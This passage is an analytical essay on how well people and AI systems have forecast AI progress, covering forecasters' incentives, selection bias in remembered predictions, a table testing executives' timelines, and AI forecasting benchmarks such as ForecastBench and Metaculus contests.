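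Finally, companies make decisions that trend lines don't account for. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it described in *Path to Astra*, and in September Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A forecaster who correctly predicted how good OpenAI's models would be in October could still have overestimated the best public score. Decisions can also speed up progress. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour about other people's progress, and announced a proof a week later.

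### What people gain from a forecast

A company leader who says general AI is two years away can raise money on that forecast now, and will already have the money if it takes five. Fortune (2025) notes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and its power supply, and quotes Dario Amodei as saying general AI "could come as early as 2026".

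This gives leaders a reason to forecast early dates, but it doesn't show that their dates are too early. Leaders also see unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the company were simply hyping its progress.

Vendors and consultants gain from forecasts that push customers to act before their competitors do. Gartner, for example, warned software executives that they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents. Consultants can sell advice just as well with a forecast of failure, so their pessimistic predictions aren't automatically more credible than their optimistic ones.

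Sceptics also have readers and reputations to keep. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent general AI gave the companies free publicity and encouraged governments to want the technology. He may be right about the publicity, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings were accurate. His own forecast is also easier to defend. If general AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, someone who says "not this year" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything else. Sceptics' more specific claims can be wrong like anyone else's. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and that Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

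People who grade their own forecasts can choose which ones to include and how generously to read them. The AI Futures Project reduced this problem by publishing its spreadsheet. OpenAI, however, chose both the definition of its "research intern" and the measurements that showed it had built one. Admitting an error can also serve the grader's interest. An author who argued that general AI might come by 2030 strengthens that argument when he concludes that he was too cautious.

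### Counting only the predictions people remember

AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one had come true. This is very weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because loud predictions aren't a random sample and one success in five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

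Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts. Of these, 900 are unremarkable and 70% of them come true, while 100 are striking and 15% of them come true. The overall success rate is about 65%. If a website records every striking forecast but only a tenth of the others, it will report a rate of 41%, even if it grades every entry correctly. If it records only the striking ones, it will report 15%.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so its success rate is zero by design. It includes Marvin Minsky's 1970 statement that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The archive is evidence that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades, but it can't show how often they are wrong.

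A list of good early calls is as selective as a list of bad ones, and it makes the forecasting record look better than it is. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls his surprise at a conference where people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom were already discussing AI takeover. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk. People who worried about AI early deserve credit for seeing that it would matter, but worrying about a subject isn't the same as making a dated forecast.

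People also tend to forget what probability a forecaster gave. The Ledger's one success is a bet by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It can be sensible to bet on an unlikely event if the odds are long enough, so winning the bet doesn't show that he expected it to happen. The only real protection against these problems is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers, as the tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP did.

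### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He also counted AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Of his own five formal forecasts, three were inside his intervals and two were much too low, although some of the questions don't resolve until the end of 2026 or later. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time.

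Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI safety, and his newsletter is about general AI. Both matter more to readers if AI is advancing faster than most people think. That is more reason to question his choice of forecasts than the outcomes he reports, because his figures for benchmarks and revenue mostly agree with other sources.

His ranking of the superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits recent results. The gap with experts that made superforecasters look so bad in 2022 may have closed. On LEAP's 2026 question about the 80% time horizon, superforecasters gave a slightly higher median than experts and expected the eight-hour mark two years sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

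The ranking would also look different after a slow period. Nearly all the questions depended on whether AI would keep improving quickly, so 18 months of fast progress favour anyone who expected it, whether or not their reasons were good. If progress had stalled in 2025, company leaders would probably have come last. Even so, the experts' and superforecasters' errors are hard to dismiss as one piece of bad luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the defence that AI capabilities rise together, so several years of low forecasts could amount to a single large miss. That works for forecasts made at the same time, but forecasters could revise their views between 2022, 2025 and 2026, and were too low on major capability questions each time. A well-calibrated forecaster has about a one-in-eight chance of being too low in three separate rounds, which suggests, though not conclusively,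 that something is wrong with the method.

The same article offers a possible explanation. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the present case, while people who reason from one big idea tend to do badly. In AI, though, one big idea, that systems keep improving as companies add computing power, may have been the better guide.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 specific milestones. About six years later, when AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the researchers' overall record to be "just right".

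### Does six months mean six to 18?

Todd suggests multiplying the timelines company leaders give by one to three, so that a prediction of six months becomes six to 18 months. It helps to test this rule on statements that other people collected. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gives two, one by Elon Musk and one by Amodei, and the table adds several from the records on code, agents and mathematics.

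| Statement | Predicted wait | What happened by December 2026 | Actual wait divided by predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code, if he meant Anthropic's | Up to 6 months | Probably true after 12 to 18 months | 2 to 3 |
| The same, if he meant everyone's code | Up to 6 months | Not true after 21 months | More than 3.5 |
| Hassabis, early 2025: Google DeepMind may solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 18 months | OpenAI announced a proof after about 20 months | About 1.1 for AI generally |
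| Musk, late 2024: AI smarter than any single human | About 12 months | Not true after about 24 months | At least 2 |
| Altman, January 2025: agents materially change what companies produce | Up to 12 months | True of a few software companies, but not of the average firm | About 1, or still open |
| Daigle, April 2026: 14 billion commits on GitHub in 2026 | About 9 months | Almost certainly true within 6 months | Less than 0.7 |

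The rule works fairly well for forecasts of what AI can do and of what happens inside an AI company. It fails for forecasts about everyone's code, because the rest of the world adopts AI more slowly than the company that makes it. GitHub's chief operating officer, who was extending a count of something already happening, forecast too low. Arvind Krishna of IBM was also too low, at least in the long run, so the rule doesn't fit every executive.

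The rule is also quite easy to satisfy, because it lets a forecast take up to three times as long as predicted. This makes it almost useless for longer forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If that is a three-year forecast, the rule allows nine years, and nobody could reject the forecast until 2034. A different rule could allow up to one extra year. For a six-month forecast, both rules allow 18 months, but the second would make Amodei's forecast testable by the end of 2028. Todd's wording doesn't make clear which rule he would choose.

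### Right about capability, wrong about society?

The writer Richard Hanania argues that people in the AI industry were clearly right that AI would improve very fast, but that the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life they predicted haven't happened.

An older result supports him. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. More recently, firms expected many more job cuts from AI than they made, and respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern.

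Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on the economy so far. But he and most other forecasters had expected none by now, so Hanania's criticism applies mainly to people who predicted early disruption. Predictions that AI will transform the economy in the 2030s can't be checked yet.

Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to capability curves, and he uses Naam's comparison to question those curves. But market indicators support him less than he suggests, because they include AI companies' revenue, which nearly everyone underestimated. Dividing forecasts into capability and society therefore puts revenue in the wrong group. The forecasts that were too low concerned what AI can do and what customers pay for it, while those that were too high mostly required organisations to rearrange work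 or the public to change its priorities.

### AI systems as forecasters

If human forecasters keep making the same mistakes, AI might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events.

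*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

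That comparison relies on superforecasters' answers from 2024, which the institute adjusts statistically because the AI systems answer newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, since it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round of human forecasts.

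Good Judgment's complaint about market questions is more serious. ForecastBench shows each system the current market price, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their scores on market questions may therefore be similar mainly because neither could add much to the market's forecast.

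Metaculus provides a cleaner test because it keeps collecting new human answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

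An AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Its developer spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on it. But the cup covers only about four months, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such results closer to exhibitions than strict contests, even though its author works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

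Start-ups in this field also claim impressive profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The Hindustan Times article gives the figure as $1.94 million and reports that it was the sixth-best return in that market's history. People hear about this result because it is extraordinary, which is the same selection problem as with remembered predictions.

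People seem to have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting too. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026 and discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. By July, AI had roughly matched that score but hadn't clearly beaten it. Metaculus (2026) projected, also in February, that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Bots nearly matched the professionals in the summer match, but those bots were specialised, while the projection was for models with a standard prompt.

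#### Does this help with questions about AI?

There is little sign so far that AI forecasts its own progress better than people do. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced a proof in September. If the proof counts as a solution, the 5% forecast gets a log loss of 4.3 bits. One question can't establish a pattern, but the shared answer is a reason not to treat AI forecasts as an independent check on human ones.

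AI forecasters may well share a method. Telling the Future says AI has a great advantage because it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. This should help with elections and interest rates, where the past is a good guide, but it could make forecasts of AI progress too low, since fast progress has few precedents and most of them are recent.

Telling the system to be bolder doesn't seem to fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI asked to assume fast progress just raises all its estimates, without working out what would follow. About a year earlier, they had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if one party won an election. A government would want to ask this kind of question about AI policy. ForecastBench scores are therefore much stronger evidence for using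 AI on ordinary short-range questions than for using it to forecast AI.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

In a first test, forecasting accuracy didn't help identify whose estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently see more or less danger than the others.

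This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants, which makes real correlations look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is barely detectable among 169 people. The questions also covered climate and nuclear weapons, so someone could score well overall despite misjudging AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Until then, a good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but not much of a reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk.
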